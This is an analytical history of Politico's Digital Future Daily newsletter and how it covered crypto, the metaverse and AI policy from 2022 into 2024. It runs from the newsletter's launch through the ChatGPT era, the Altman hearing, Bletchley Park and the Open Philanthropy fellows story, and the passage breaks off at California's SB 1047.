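# Politico's Digital Future Daily and its coverage of AI policy, 2022 to 2025

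## The newsletter and its first year: crypto, Web3 and the metaverse

Digital Future Daily (DFD) is an email newsletter about emerging technology and political power that the American news company Politico launched in spring 2022. Derek Robertson led it, and Ben Schreckinger wrote about cryptocurrency for it. It first focused on crypto and the metaverse, the virtual successor to the internet that Meta was promoting at the time, and gave AI more and more room after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The editions are useful as a dated record of what Washington reporters and the people they interviewed thought about AI rules before anyone knew which bills would pass. They survive mainly as copies of the emails on obscure blogs, or as excerpts that think tanks kept because a colleague appears in them, so the number of surviving editions on a topic is a poor guide to how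 often DFD covered it.

### Politico, the launch and the format

Politico launched in 2007, and the German publisher Axel Springer bought it in October 2021. In mid-2022 Politico reported 700 staff in North America, more than half of them editorial, and nearly 200 more at its European edition. Politico says it writes for "the powerful", and above all for people with a "political, professional or financial stake" in policy. It sells them Politico Pro, a policy newsfeed for professionals, and also publishes many newsletters. The best known is Playbook, a morning newsletter on Washington politics. Poynter (2017) cited a Wall Street Journal figure that Playbook had gained 130,000 subscribers since its first author, Mike Allen, left. That was a rise of about a quarter, which implies a list of roughly 650,000. No such figure for Digital Future Daily has surfaced.

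On the morning of Tuesday 5 April 2022, Lizza and Daniels (2022) announced in the Playbook edition *Why Biden's base is in distress* that Politico had launched DFD as an afternoon newsletter, and they linked to the first edition. Because that afternoon edition was already online in the morning, DFD must have started by Monday 4 April. The first edition has not turned up, and the earliest surviving text is from 13 April. Robertson was returning to Politico to run the newsletter, and Schreckinger would take it over twice a week to cover crypto and blockchain. Crypto therefore had a large regular share of the week from the start, while AI had no regular slot.

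Stephen Heuser, then the editor of Politico Magazine, designed the newsletter. In a staff memo that Talking Biz News published, Politico's global managing editor Sudeep Reddy called Heuser the "architect" of DFD and named him the company's first global technology editor, with staff on both sides of the Atlantic to draw on. Reddy described DFD as a preview of that job and a franchise that Politico meant to keep building. By November 2022, the contact list at the foot of each email consisted of Schreckinger, Robertson, Heuser and Benton Ives.

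The same footer offered readers a link to a mission statement. The surviving copies have lost the link, and the statement has not turned up elsewhere. The nearest substitute is a house advertisement in the Playbook issue of 5 April, in which Politico promised an in-depth look at how new technology would change civic and political life, with activism, fundraising, lobbying and legislating as the examples. (The advertisement also calls DFD "our morning technology newsletter, re-imagined", which may mean that DFD was a remake of Politico's older letter, Morning Tech. The time stamps on the April editions are from four o'clock in the afternoon.)

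A typical edition opens with a tagline about technology "upending the global economy and its power structures", which was still in use in April 2024. It then has a lead article, often an interview, followed by one or two short items and a list of five links. Early editions also included a lighter piece headed "Afternoon Snack" during the first weeks. The Friday edition was The Future in Five Questions, in which one guest answered a fixed set of questions about an underrated big idea, an overhyped technology, a book that shaped the guest's idea of the future, something government should be doing about technology, and the surprise of the year. Some of the short items relay what other Politico reporters had written for Pro subscribers.

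Many editions had a corporate sponsor. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, sponsored the 30 November 2022 edition. Samsung sponsored *5 questions for ITIF's Daniel Castro* (Robertson, 2024), and Meta sponsored *A promise to remake the web with blockchain* (Robertson, 2024). A group called Spectrum for the Future sponsored *Metaverse policy gets closer to home* (Robertson, 2023).

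Sponsorship shows who thought DFD's readers worth paying to reach. CTIA used its space to argue that the government should set aside more radio spectrum for the exclusive use of licensed carriers, a message aimed more at legislators and their staff than at phone buyers. Sponsorship doesn't show that a sponsor saw or shaped the copy, and nothing Robertson wrote in the CTIA edition touches on spectrum. Meta's influence is harder to judge because DFD wrote about Meta's own products. Robertson was sharply critical of the company in April 2022, but the Meta sponsorship on record comes two years later, so those pieces can't show whether the coverage stayed critical while Meta was paying. Politico's *Meta gets meta on metaverse* (2023) leads with an article based on a report that Meta had given exclusively to DFD. Such exclusives arguably deserve closer attention than advertisements because they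 partly determine the day's subject, which advertisements leave to the editors.

### Who polices a virtual world

The terms Web3 and metaverse recur throughout the newsletter's first year. Web3 was a proposed internet in which people would hold their assets and identities on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, instead of in accounts on a company's platform. The metaverse meant shared virtual spaces, often entered with a headset, that Meta and others promoted as the next internet. Wheeler (2022), in *Who Will Make the Rules for the Metaverse?*, expected a less novel pastiche of existing platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, with virtual reality and AI added. NFTs linked the two ideas. An NFT is a blockchain record of ownership for a digital item, and enthusiasts hoped NFTs would let people carry property from one virtual world to another.

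Robertson's two surviving editions from April 2022 are both about the metaverse. They come from the press files of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and neither cutting has the newsletter's masthead. The 20 April cutting ends with the list "The Future in Five Links", which identifies it as Digital Future Daily (DFD). The 13 April cutting lacks that list but is almost certainly DFD too, because it has the "Afternoon Snack", the same hour of publication and the same run of short signed items.

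On 13 April, Robertson (2022) asked in *Crimefighting in the metaverse* who would protect people in virtual spaces, and found that for the time being it was mostly the companies. Meta had put an invisible bubble around each user's avatar in Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform, to keep others from coming too close. The bubble was compulsory at first and later optional. The courts had barely caught up with the ordinary internet. Two people arrested over a $3.6 billion bitcoin theft were charged with laundering the money, not stealing it, and victims of cyberstalking still had to work through a patchwork of local, state and federal agencies. Pin Lean Lau, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, wondered whether avatars might need some form of legal personhood, as extensions of the people who operate them.

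The piece was prompted by a report that the XR Association, the trade group for virtual-reality companies, released that day. The report, written at the Bipartisan Policy Center, recommended a review of existing law. Robertson added a Morning Consult poll in which 70 percent of respondents called virtual abuse a problem, but that total combines "minor" with "major" and gives little indication of urgency. Will Duffield, a Cato policy analyst, said in the piece that the question with a new technology is always what "the first politically salient incident" will be.

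Robertson mentioned AI twice in that edition, both times in passing. In an item on Microsoft president Brad Smith's support for a federal digital regulator, he listed crypto, the metaverse and advanced machine learning together as young technologies, and said it was impossible to know whether a longer period without oversight would benefit them. In a note on virtual film sets, he wrote that humans still had the advantage in screenwriting, "for now". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who wrote the metaverse paper, wanted a regulator and was delighted by Smith's support. He also made the same point as Duffield, telling Robertson that Washington usually needs a disaster, a "breakthrough event", before it builds serious protections.

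A week later the newsletter covered political speech. Emily Baker-White, a BuzzFeed News reporter, had built a private world in Horizon Worlds and filled it with conspiracy slogans of the kind Meta removed from Facebook. Moderators did nothing for a day and a half. A colleague then reported the world, and a moderator eventually decided that it broke no rules. Meta took it down only after BuzzFeed contacted the company's press office.

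Robertson (2022), in *Politics in the metaverse*, drew a hopeful lesson from what most readers would take for a moderation failure. He pointed out that only four reporters ever saw the space, and that talk may travel slowly and reach few people in a place that imitates physical presence. Duffield, again the main expert, explained that a speaker in virtual reality has to stand somewhere and be heard, so speech stays "local and ephemeral". Robertson added that such closed-off spaces lack the central feed through which social media can capture a whole public's attention at once. The argument is ingenious, but a private room with four visitors doesn't show how fast a rumor would spread through a crowded one. The argument also assumes that a company that makes its money from attention would never add a feed. Robertson conceded that the discussion was mostly speculative and that "there's not much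 of a Metaverse yet".

The edition's second item, which has aged better because it is about money, covered Meta's plan to take up to 47.5 percent of people's earnings from virtual goods sold in Horizon Worlds. Meta would charge 30 percent for the use of its headset store and another 17.5 percent for the virtual world. Mark Zuckerberg had publicly attacked Apple for charging 30 percent in its App Store. Robertson compared Meta's fee with those of other gaming platforms, several of which also charge in tiers, and suggested that a metaverse owner resembled a government collecting taxes more than a mall's landlord.

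By September, supporters of the technology were voicing doubts too. Rep. Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat and former Microsoft executive, had helped found the Reality Caucus, a bipartisan group in Congress that promotes understanding of virtual reality. In one of Politico's Friday interviews that month, she named the metaverse as the most overhyped technology, because the hype "quickly shifted from excitement to jargon". She preferred to talk about medical, educational and workforce uses of headsets. She wanted a national privacy law from the government, and said the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing, had surprised her most that year. The interview ran two months before ChatGPT was released, and she did not mention AI in any of her five answers.

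### Crypto falls apart

Crypto had a far worse year than the metaverse. *Crypto crumbles. Scrutiny will follow* (O'Donnell and Weaver, 2022), in Politico's finance newsletter Morning Money, described a slump in Bitcoin and Ether in May and the "death spiral" of a popular stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady price. On 11 November, the exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, resigned as chief executive (*SBF's disgrace could make things awkward for Gary Gensler and the Democrats*, Fortune, 2022). The lender BlockFi, which had taken a $400 million credit line from FTX, halted customer withdrawals.

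Bankman-Fried had been a familiar figure in Washington and had appeared before the Senate Agriculture Committee that February. In *Why Congress should shoulder some responsibility for the FTX fiasco*, Carpenter (2022) called him the biggest culprit but also put some of the blame on legislators. A month later, McHugh (2022) ran an interview in the evening newsletter Politico Nightly on how little the crash had settled. The crash had scared Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, into talking about legislation, but the old fight over which regulator should police which businesses continued.

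No DFD edition on any of these crashes has turned up. That is weak evidence that DFD didn't cover them, since a writer with two crypto editions a week can hardly have ignored FTX. Politico still treated DFD as its crypto newsletter. It had planned its first crypto conference for 1 December 2022, with Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Cynthia Lummis among the speakers, but postponed it until 2023. The event page, Politico's *2022 Crypto Summit* (2022), gives no reason for the delay, though FTX had gone bankrupt less than three weeks before the planned date. The page refers guests to DFD for the latest on crypto.

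### The edition of 30 November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT the day before that conference would have opened. The DFD edition from that afternoon, which survives in full in a repost, does not mention ChatGPT. The Benton Institute for Broadband & Society's *Daily Digest 12/1/2022 (Christine Anne Perfect)* (2022) listed the edition's lead article under Robertson's name the next day.

The lead item in *The GOP's new path to the future* (Robertson, 2022) was about Republicans who had come to support subsidizing industry. Robertson named Senator Todd Young, a chief driver of the CHIPS and Science Act, and Senator-elect J.D. Vance. He also interviewed Wells King, the research director of American Compass, a conservative think tank that favors industrial policy. King rejected the idea that "permissionless innovation", meaning innovation without prior government approval, had made Silicon Valley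 great. He argued that public money was responsible for much of its success. He gave the CHIPS Act an A for bringing chip factories home and a C for getting ahead of China in research. His coalition would join national security hawks with social conservatives worried about family and community, and free-marketeers would be welcome but no longer "in the driver's seat".

The interview is good but one-sided. It includes no response from a free-market Republican, and the only source for the claim that donors were losing faith in Reagan-era economics is the interviewee, who hoped it was true. Still, Robertson identified a real division on the right between people who see the state as an obstacle to technology and people who want the state to steer it.

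The second item made fun of the European Commission, whose foreign aid department had held a party in its own metaverse to interest young Europeans in the EU's work. Almost nobody came. Tristan Fiedler had reported the story for Pro subscribers that morning. Robertson put attendance at five, but in the tweet he quoted, the Devex journalist Vince Chadwick counted "roughly five other humans" besides himself. Chadwick also gave the well-known €387,000 figure as the price of the virtual world, not the party. Robertson then presented the flop as a sign of how "proactive" the EU was on metaverse policy, though a poorly attended party is odd evidence for that. His stronger example was that European courts would soon have to decide whether the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covered the metaverse.

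The third item, about 200 words long, covered AI policy. The day before, the Mozilla Foundation had held an online panel on how the EU's draft AI Act should treat "general-purpose" models such as OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E. Such models are hard to fit into a law that classifies AI systems by use, because one model can have many uses and its developer may know of only a few. The panelists worried that the draft would do too little against bias and would favor the largest companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wanted a mandatory assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla asked for transparency and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face asked for investment in infrastructure that smaller firms could use.

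With hindsight, this item mattered most, and the final AI Act does place duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Robertson mentioned that Gahntz had made the point about tech giants to DFD before, so the newsletter had been following the question for some time. It covered AI policy before ChatGPT, but as a specialist and largely European subject, and that day the item ranked below a story about a failed party. The item covers worries about bias, market power and redress, but not the possibility that advanced AI might escape human control.

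### Crypto after FTX

Two months later, on 30 January, Schreckinger (2023) again led with crypto. In *2023's crypto characters to watch*, he asked who would become the industry's public face now that Bankman-Fried was under indictment. He found most of the obvious candidates in trouble. Changpeng Zhao of the exchange Binance reportedly faced possible criminal charges, and Coinbase, under Brian Armstrong, was laying off a fifth of its staff. Schreckinger guessed that a crisis would favor thinkers over moguls, and he proposed three. Adam Back had invented a precursor to Bitcoin and corresponded with its pseudonymous creator. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had spent the boom publishing on number theory while others built businesses on his invention. Silvio Micali, the founder of the Algorand blockchain, had won the Turing Award and helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs,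 which let one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything else.

The piece holds up as an account of where the ideas in crypto came from, but it was weaker as a forecast, because nothing in Schreckinger's three profiles suggests that any of these men wanted the job he described, representing the industry in Washington. When Robertson needed a blockchain evangelist for the Meta-sponsored edition of April 2024, he chose an investor, Chris Dixon of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The footer of the January edition discloses that Schreckinger himself invests in cryptocurrency, but he wrote that crypto had not proved its significance on any scale comparable to that of computing.

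Below his article, Robertson included a short item about Rep. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat who had asked ChatGPT for a 100-word speech supporting a joint American and Israeli AI research center and then read it on the House floor. Robertson found the speech dry and formal, and thought that made it more convincing as a congressman's work.

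## The turn to AI after ChatGPT, 2023

The earliest surviving edition to mention ChatGPT, dated 30 January 2023, has an item on Jake Auchincloss's ChatGPT speech. No edition from ChatGPT's first months that led with the chatbot has turned up. DFD devoted the last week of April to generative AI, with subjects including Drake and The Weeknd, language models in the doctor's office, China and Congress.

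*5 questions for Fairplay AI's Kareem Saleh* (Chatterjee, 2023) ran on Friday 28 April. Mohar Chatterjee had joined the newsletter's list of writers since November, and Saleh ran a company that checks lenders' software for discrimination. Saleh chose "Fairness-as-a-Service" as his underrated big idea, meaning tools that find and correct biased decisions in real time, which is close to what his company sells. His answer on regulation was more useful. He said finance, health care and employment already had rules for checking models, which regulators could update, while social media, education and criminal justice would probably need a new regulatory body. The edition mentions the danger of AI escaping human control only in a joke it ran as the tweet of the day.

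The Friday format also let mistakes through. Saleh said that ten times as many quantum bits give a thousand times the computing power, and Chatterjee printed the claim without comment. In fact, adding ten quantum bits multiplies the number of states a machine can represent by about a thousand.

### The Altman hearing and the extinction statement

*Inside the AI culture war* (Schreckinger, 2023) appeared on 15 May, the day before OpenAI's chief executive first testified to Congress. It described AI researchers as split into two camps. One worked on harms already happening, such as biased screening of job applicants. The other worried about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The first camp thought the second was old, white and lost in science fiction, while the second thought the first was putting a narrow set of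 issues ahead of the survival of the species.

Schreckinger sided with a third group, who said the camps had more in common than they admitted. Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, saw no need to choose between them, and the group argued that research on bias would also produce tools for dealing with later dangers. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute suggested that both camps scrutinize companies like Microsoft and Google. The group's argument is sensible, but researchers who share methods can still compete for the same grants and for senators' time.

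Much of the rest is gossip from anonymous researchers, including a story about a long argument over whether turning off a light was worth the trouble. Schreckinger wrote that the feud was "sabotaging an effective AI response" but quoted no official who had held back because of it. He also described effective altruists, many of whom work on existential risk, as members of a utilitarian movement "sponsored by Sam Bankman-Fried". Bankman-Fried's company had gone bankrupt six months earlier, and Schreckinger didn't mention Open Philanthropy, the movement's larger funder.

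The hearing took place on 16 May before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Cheddar reported that Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. In Politico's news report, *AI hearing leaves Washington with 3 big questions*, Chatterjee was fairly impressed by how quickly the senators got into the details of policy.

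Writing in the newsletter two days later, Robertson (2023) was less impressed. In *The one big problem Washington faces on AI*, he complained that lawmakers were applying the vocabulary of the social media years to a new technology. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told him that people were "borrowing mental models from data privacy debates from five years ago". Hammond also pointed out that Altman's proposal was narrow, requiring licenses only for highly sophisticated autonomous agents or for AI that could design a new pathogen.

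Robertson's other experts disagreed about who should regulate AI. Tom Wheeler, whom DFD had consulted on the metaverse, wanted a new agency and a "duty of care" requiring companies to identify and reduce the harms their products may cause. Robertson noted that developers often can't explain what happens inside their own systems, which makes it hard to say which harms they should have foreseen. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, whom Robertson quoted from Morning Tech, preferred the existing regulators because they know their industries. Neil Chilson of Stand Together asked what problem a new agency would solve, and worried about losing ground to China. Robertson could have made his complaint about Wheeler too, since Wheeler praised the Digital Platform Commission Act, a bill that came out of the social media debate.

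Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, when he stressed the need to keep ill-considered regulation from slowing American AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Given Hammond's remark, this seems less of a reversal of Altman's earlier request for an agency.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. No DFD edition on the statement has turned up. The nearest in date, *AI vs. Nukes* (Berg and Chatterjee, 2023), from 25 May, is about weapons. It led with Rep. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat who thought killer robots might already be here and was challenging the Pentagon over them.

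An earlier open letter, in March, had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading labs, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Schreckinger gave that letter one sentence, describing it as a new flashpoint in the feud. The May statement fits poorly with his account of a quarrel among academics in a few college towns, because two weeks after that account, the heads of the companies building the technology publicly took one side.

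### Two editions from September

"The plan for AI to eat the world" (Robertson, 2023), from 6 September, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Robertson defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence and capability. Robertson read Steven Levy's long profile of OpenAI, published in Wired the day before, as a political document. If OpenAI's leaders believe that AGI is inevitable and will transform the world, he argued, then their mission is political even if it matches neither party's program. He asked who would be spared the painful transition, and who had decided that Sam Altman's team should set its terms.

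Robertson's best evidence was a clause that Levy had found in OpenAI's restructuring documents, which said that if the company creates AGI, all financial arrangements "will be reconsidered". Robertson interpreted this as provisions for a world where "our current contracts and currencies have no value", and then as a biblical Jubilee that cancels all debts. That greatly overstates the clause, which may only have warned investors that they could lose their returns.

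Robertson then asked why the government wasn't kicking down OpenAI's doors. Part of his answer was that in a free-enterprise society, it is as legal for Altman to build AGI as to build a dating app. OpenAI had also taken care to agree with the White House's principles. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, had told Levy that the company consulted misinformation experts before releasing GPT-2 in 2019. Some OpenAI executives were still dissatisfied and left to found Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted to set safety standards that competitors would have to match. (Robertson dates the split to 2019, but Politico called Anthropic a two-year-old company in October 2023.) Robertson closed with Hammond's warning that governments, once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty, "will be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion".

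The article's question of who gave OpenAI the authority is better than those in most coverage of AGI, because it matters even to someone who doubts that AGI will arrive soon. But the whole lead is secondhand, with quotations from Wired, The New York Times and Hammond's blog. The computer scientists who doubted that AGI was possible appear only in a parenthesis.

The short items below it are more concrete. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Politico's podcast that the U.S. government should limit sales of AI hardware and appoint a cabinet-level regulator. California Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered state agencies to study the risks of AI and write rules for their own use of it.

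Three weeks later, Politico held an AI and technology summit in Washington. *Why AI is such a hard problem for DC* (Robertson, 2023) reported on it the next day, 28 September. The speakers found China easier to discuss than regulation. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked startups how stupid they would feel if they had bet on relations with China staying the same or improving. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director for AI, warned of Chinese cyberattacks.

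Lawmakers were still at an early stage on domestic rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and vice chair of the congressional AI caucus, asked whether Congress should create a new agency or give existing regulators more power over AI in their own fields. In May, Robertson had quoted Wheeler and Omaar giving opposite answers to that question. Senator Todd Young thought it "very likely" that the current Congress would pass at least some narrow rules. Rep. Ted Lieu cited the fight over a government shutdown as another obstacle, and Senator Ed Markey wanted protections for children. A Qualcomm vice president said that "quite a few of us have our own set of guardrails", which supported Robertson's conclusion that Silicon Valley was still in control.

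Young was right, but barely. In December, DFD relayed Chatterjee's report for Pro subscribers that the annual defense bill contained the most serious AI regulation Washington had yet enacted. The bill set up a program that pays people to find flaws in AI models at the Pentagon, a competition for watermarking software, and several studies.

Attendees polled at the summit worried more about existential risk than about global competition. Robertson reported the result in half a sentence, without figures. The result is striking because so much of the talk on stage was about China, although people who attend a Politico summit are not a representative sample of the public.

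The same edition briefly covers a New York Times essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who sorted the AI debate into three camps. "Doomsayers" fear extinction, "reformers" fear that AI will entrench existing inequalities, and "warriors" want to beat China. These differences help explain why politicians who all call AI dangerous can't agree on a bill. A fear of extinction leads to controls on the largest models, a fear of discrimination to rules on hiring and lending, and a fear of China to chip restrictions and military spending.

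But the scheme leaves out the companies, their investors, and people like Chilson who saw no case for new rules yet. It also sorts people by what they fear, while Obernolte asked which institution should act. Altman wanted a new agency to license dangerous models, and Wheeler wanted one to police digital platforms. Hammond fits no camp, since he feared both AGI and the state's reaction to it. Calling people "doomsayers" dismisses their view before stating it, and Robertson made this worse by describing the camp as "obsessed". Schneier and Sanders told readers to look past the camps' claims to the contest over control and resources. Robertson's lead article, which discusses guardrails that companies write for themselves, shows that contest better than his item on the essay.

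### The Senate forums, Biden's order and Bletchley Park

According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings insufficient for AI and held a series of forums instead. More than 60 senators attended the first, a closed-door session on 13 September, along with Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). By December the Senate had heard 165 guests in nine sessions, and Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer called a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious". No DFD edition about the forums has turned up. The edition of 28 September quotes Young, one of Schumer's three partners on AI legislation, but doesn't mention the forums.

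President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test data with the government, as Axios' *AI+* (2023) reported that day. The order ran to more than 100 pages and covered algorithmic discrimination and future models that might help someone make a bioweapon, according to Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*. No edition of Digital Future Daily that led with the signing has turned up, but in December the newsletter led with a story about who had influenced the order.

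The British summit did get a lead article. *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023) reported that the EU and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *A prism on the AI future* (Robertson, 2023) called most of its language boilerplate and looked at what the participants themselves said. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak feared that AI might wipe out humanity and wanted to rein in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Vice President Kamala Harris preferred to talk about harms already under way, and asked whether a flood of AI disinformation was not "existential for democracy".

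Harris used "existential" more broadly than Sunak, to describe a threat to a political system, so the shared word makes their disagreement look smaller than it was. Robertson did see the practical problem that governments could mention both kinds of risk in a declaration but had limited political capital for regulation.

Robertson then reported the industry's complaints. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that the many competing efforts to regulate didn't fit together, and that governments hadn't even agreed on what a frontier model was. Open-source advocates, including Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, had shared a letter with DFD that warned against rules that would concentrate power in a few companies. Two of the edition's critics therefore worked for Meta, which had an interest in releasing its models openly. The edition gives the case for Sunak's fear only in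 Robertson's summary, which calls it "speculation among some academics" and developers.

### Open Philanthropy and the congressional fellows

Politico's most contentious AI story of the year was a news investigation published outside DFD. In mid-October, Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Schumer's three partners, Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who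 came straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

Bordelon also traced the funding to think tanks. The RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million since its founding. In April, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had emailed out a licensing proposal and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president.

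Critics said this network drew attention away from AI's present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, privacy and copyright, and that licensing would protect the largest firms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might give the subject only "one shot" before losing interest.

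Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organization played no active role in choosing or placing fellows and also funded people who didn't share its worries. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, whose systems are less dangerous. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk or steer them to particular offices. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND's spokesman said analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

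Bordelon documented the placements and grants well, and showed that a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. He didn't show that a fellow had changed a bill, and Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. The article also includes an exception to the idea that the network served the AI companies, since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing. The charge that catastrophic risks crowded out present harms is weaker against the White House, because Biden's order, two weeks later, dealt with discrimination as well as bioweapons, and Harris went to Bletchley to argue for attention to present harms. This evidence doesn't settle whether the charge holds for Congress, which passed no broad law on either kind of risk that year.

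The article covers least well the question of whether the risk is real. The critics in it call the fear science fiction, and the replies it prints are almost all about money and independence. It mentions that figures from the companies had signed the May extinction statement, but doesn't name Hinton or Bengio, the two signatories whose support is hardest to explain by Open Philanthropy's grants.

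Other newsletters picked up the story at once. On 17 October, Lazzaro (2023) retold it in Fortune's AI newsletter under the title *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". This wording was stronger than Bordelon's, and Lazzaro left out all the replies. Lazzaro did add the useful comparison that five big technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

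Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon for DFD's 18 December edition, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, about a follow-up to his October story. No October edition of DFD on the original story has turned up. By December, Bordelon had reported that RAND staff helped to shape parts of Biden's order, and had obtained a recording of RAND employees worrying about the organization's AI work. He told Schreckinger that the grants had a "chilling effect" on policy experts who wanted evidence before acting on existential risk.

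Schreckinger asked some good questions, including what was wrong with the funding if the funder didn't dictate recommendations. But he was interviewing a colleague, and the interview included no response from RAND or Open Philanthropy. Bordelon said that even critics thought most effective altruists were true believers. He also offered the explanation that the focus on catastrophe was a "deliberate distraction" from rules that would hurt the companies. Both explanations can be true only if they describe different people, and Bordelon didn't say who the cynics were.

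Bordelon added two groups that Schneier and Sanders had left out. "Effective accelerationists" wanted AI to advance without restriction, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz increasingly worried that effective altruists were slowing it down. Many working researchers expected AI to develop in fits and starts like any other technology, but he said their view attracted little money or attention.

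### The metaverse and blockchain remain

Just below that interview, Robertson reported that a group of political committees had raised $78 million to elect candidates friendly to crypto. DFD still covered crypto and Web3 alongside AI. Its edition on the Altman hearing in May also had a Web3 item about an investment firm that thought scams and regulation threatened a user-owned metaverse.

In June, Digital Future Daily led with a metaverse report that Meta had given it exclusively. Kevin Chan, a policy director at Meta, said the report would help governments measure how ready their countries were for virtual worlds. He thought existing laws covered most of what the metaverse needed. The interviewer pressed him on why the report included so little about China and whether Apple's absence from industry efforts was a problem, and he answered cautiously.

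On 27 September, during Politico's own AI summit, Robertson led with Meta's new Quest 3 headset. He admitted that DFD didn't usually cover product launches, but he made an exception because the headset showed wearers a clear view of the room around them, and so collected data about bystanders who had never agreed to it. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, warned at the summit that there was "no AI exemption" from existing law. Robertson placed that second, though coming from her it would have been the bigger policy story on most days.

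The order was the same on 7 December. In *Metaverse classes are in session*, Robertson (2023) put on a headset to meet Clegg and professors who taught in virtual reality. Nearly all the professors were enthusiastic, but they had all joined Meta's program. Next came a poll on AI regulation, about three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. The AI Policy Institute, which shared the poll exclusively with DFD, found that 59 percent of respondents thought the affair increased the need for regulation. Half of the respondents had heard nothing about it, so the figure probably reflects a general wish for regulation more than a reaction to the news.

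Meta had supplied the material for all three of these leads through a report, a demonstration and a virtual meeting. That access may explain better than public demand why the newsletter kept covering the metaverse. By November, AI had also become an argument for the metaverse. A short item in the Bletchley edition relayed a forecast from the consulting firm Activate, which counted people who play games like Minecraft as metaverse users. Activate predicted more than 600 million users by 2026, with generative AI helping them build their own spaces.

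An April 2024 edition of the newsletter still led with blockchain, when Robertson reviewed Chris Dixon's book on the technology. Dixon distinguishes the "computer", software that lets people own their digital identities, from the "casino" of speculation in tokens. Robertson doubted that the two can be separated so easily, because Dixon's networks rely on tokens to reward the people who build and use them. Three items on AI followed. The first covered Gary Marcus's advice to Congress to require consent for training data and to hold AI companies liable for harm.

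## SB 1047, state bills and rules abroad, 2024

While Congress held forums and hearings, California's SB 1047 came closer than any federal proposal to putting binding safety duties on the makers of frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. DFD came to the bill late, after Politico's California newsletters had been covering it. Only two surviving editions lead with it, one from early September, when the bill was already awaiting Newsom's decision, and one from three days after the veto.

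### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations in training, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, which has close ties to effective altruism, explained in a podcast that the bill also covered anyone who took an open model of that size and spent another $10 million fine-tuning it, or training it further to adapt it. No model existing at the time met these conditions.

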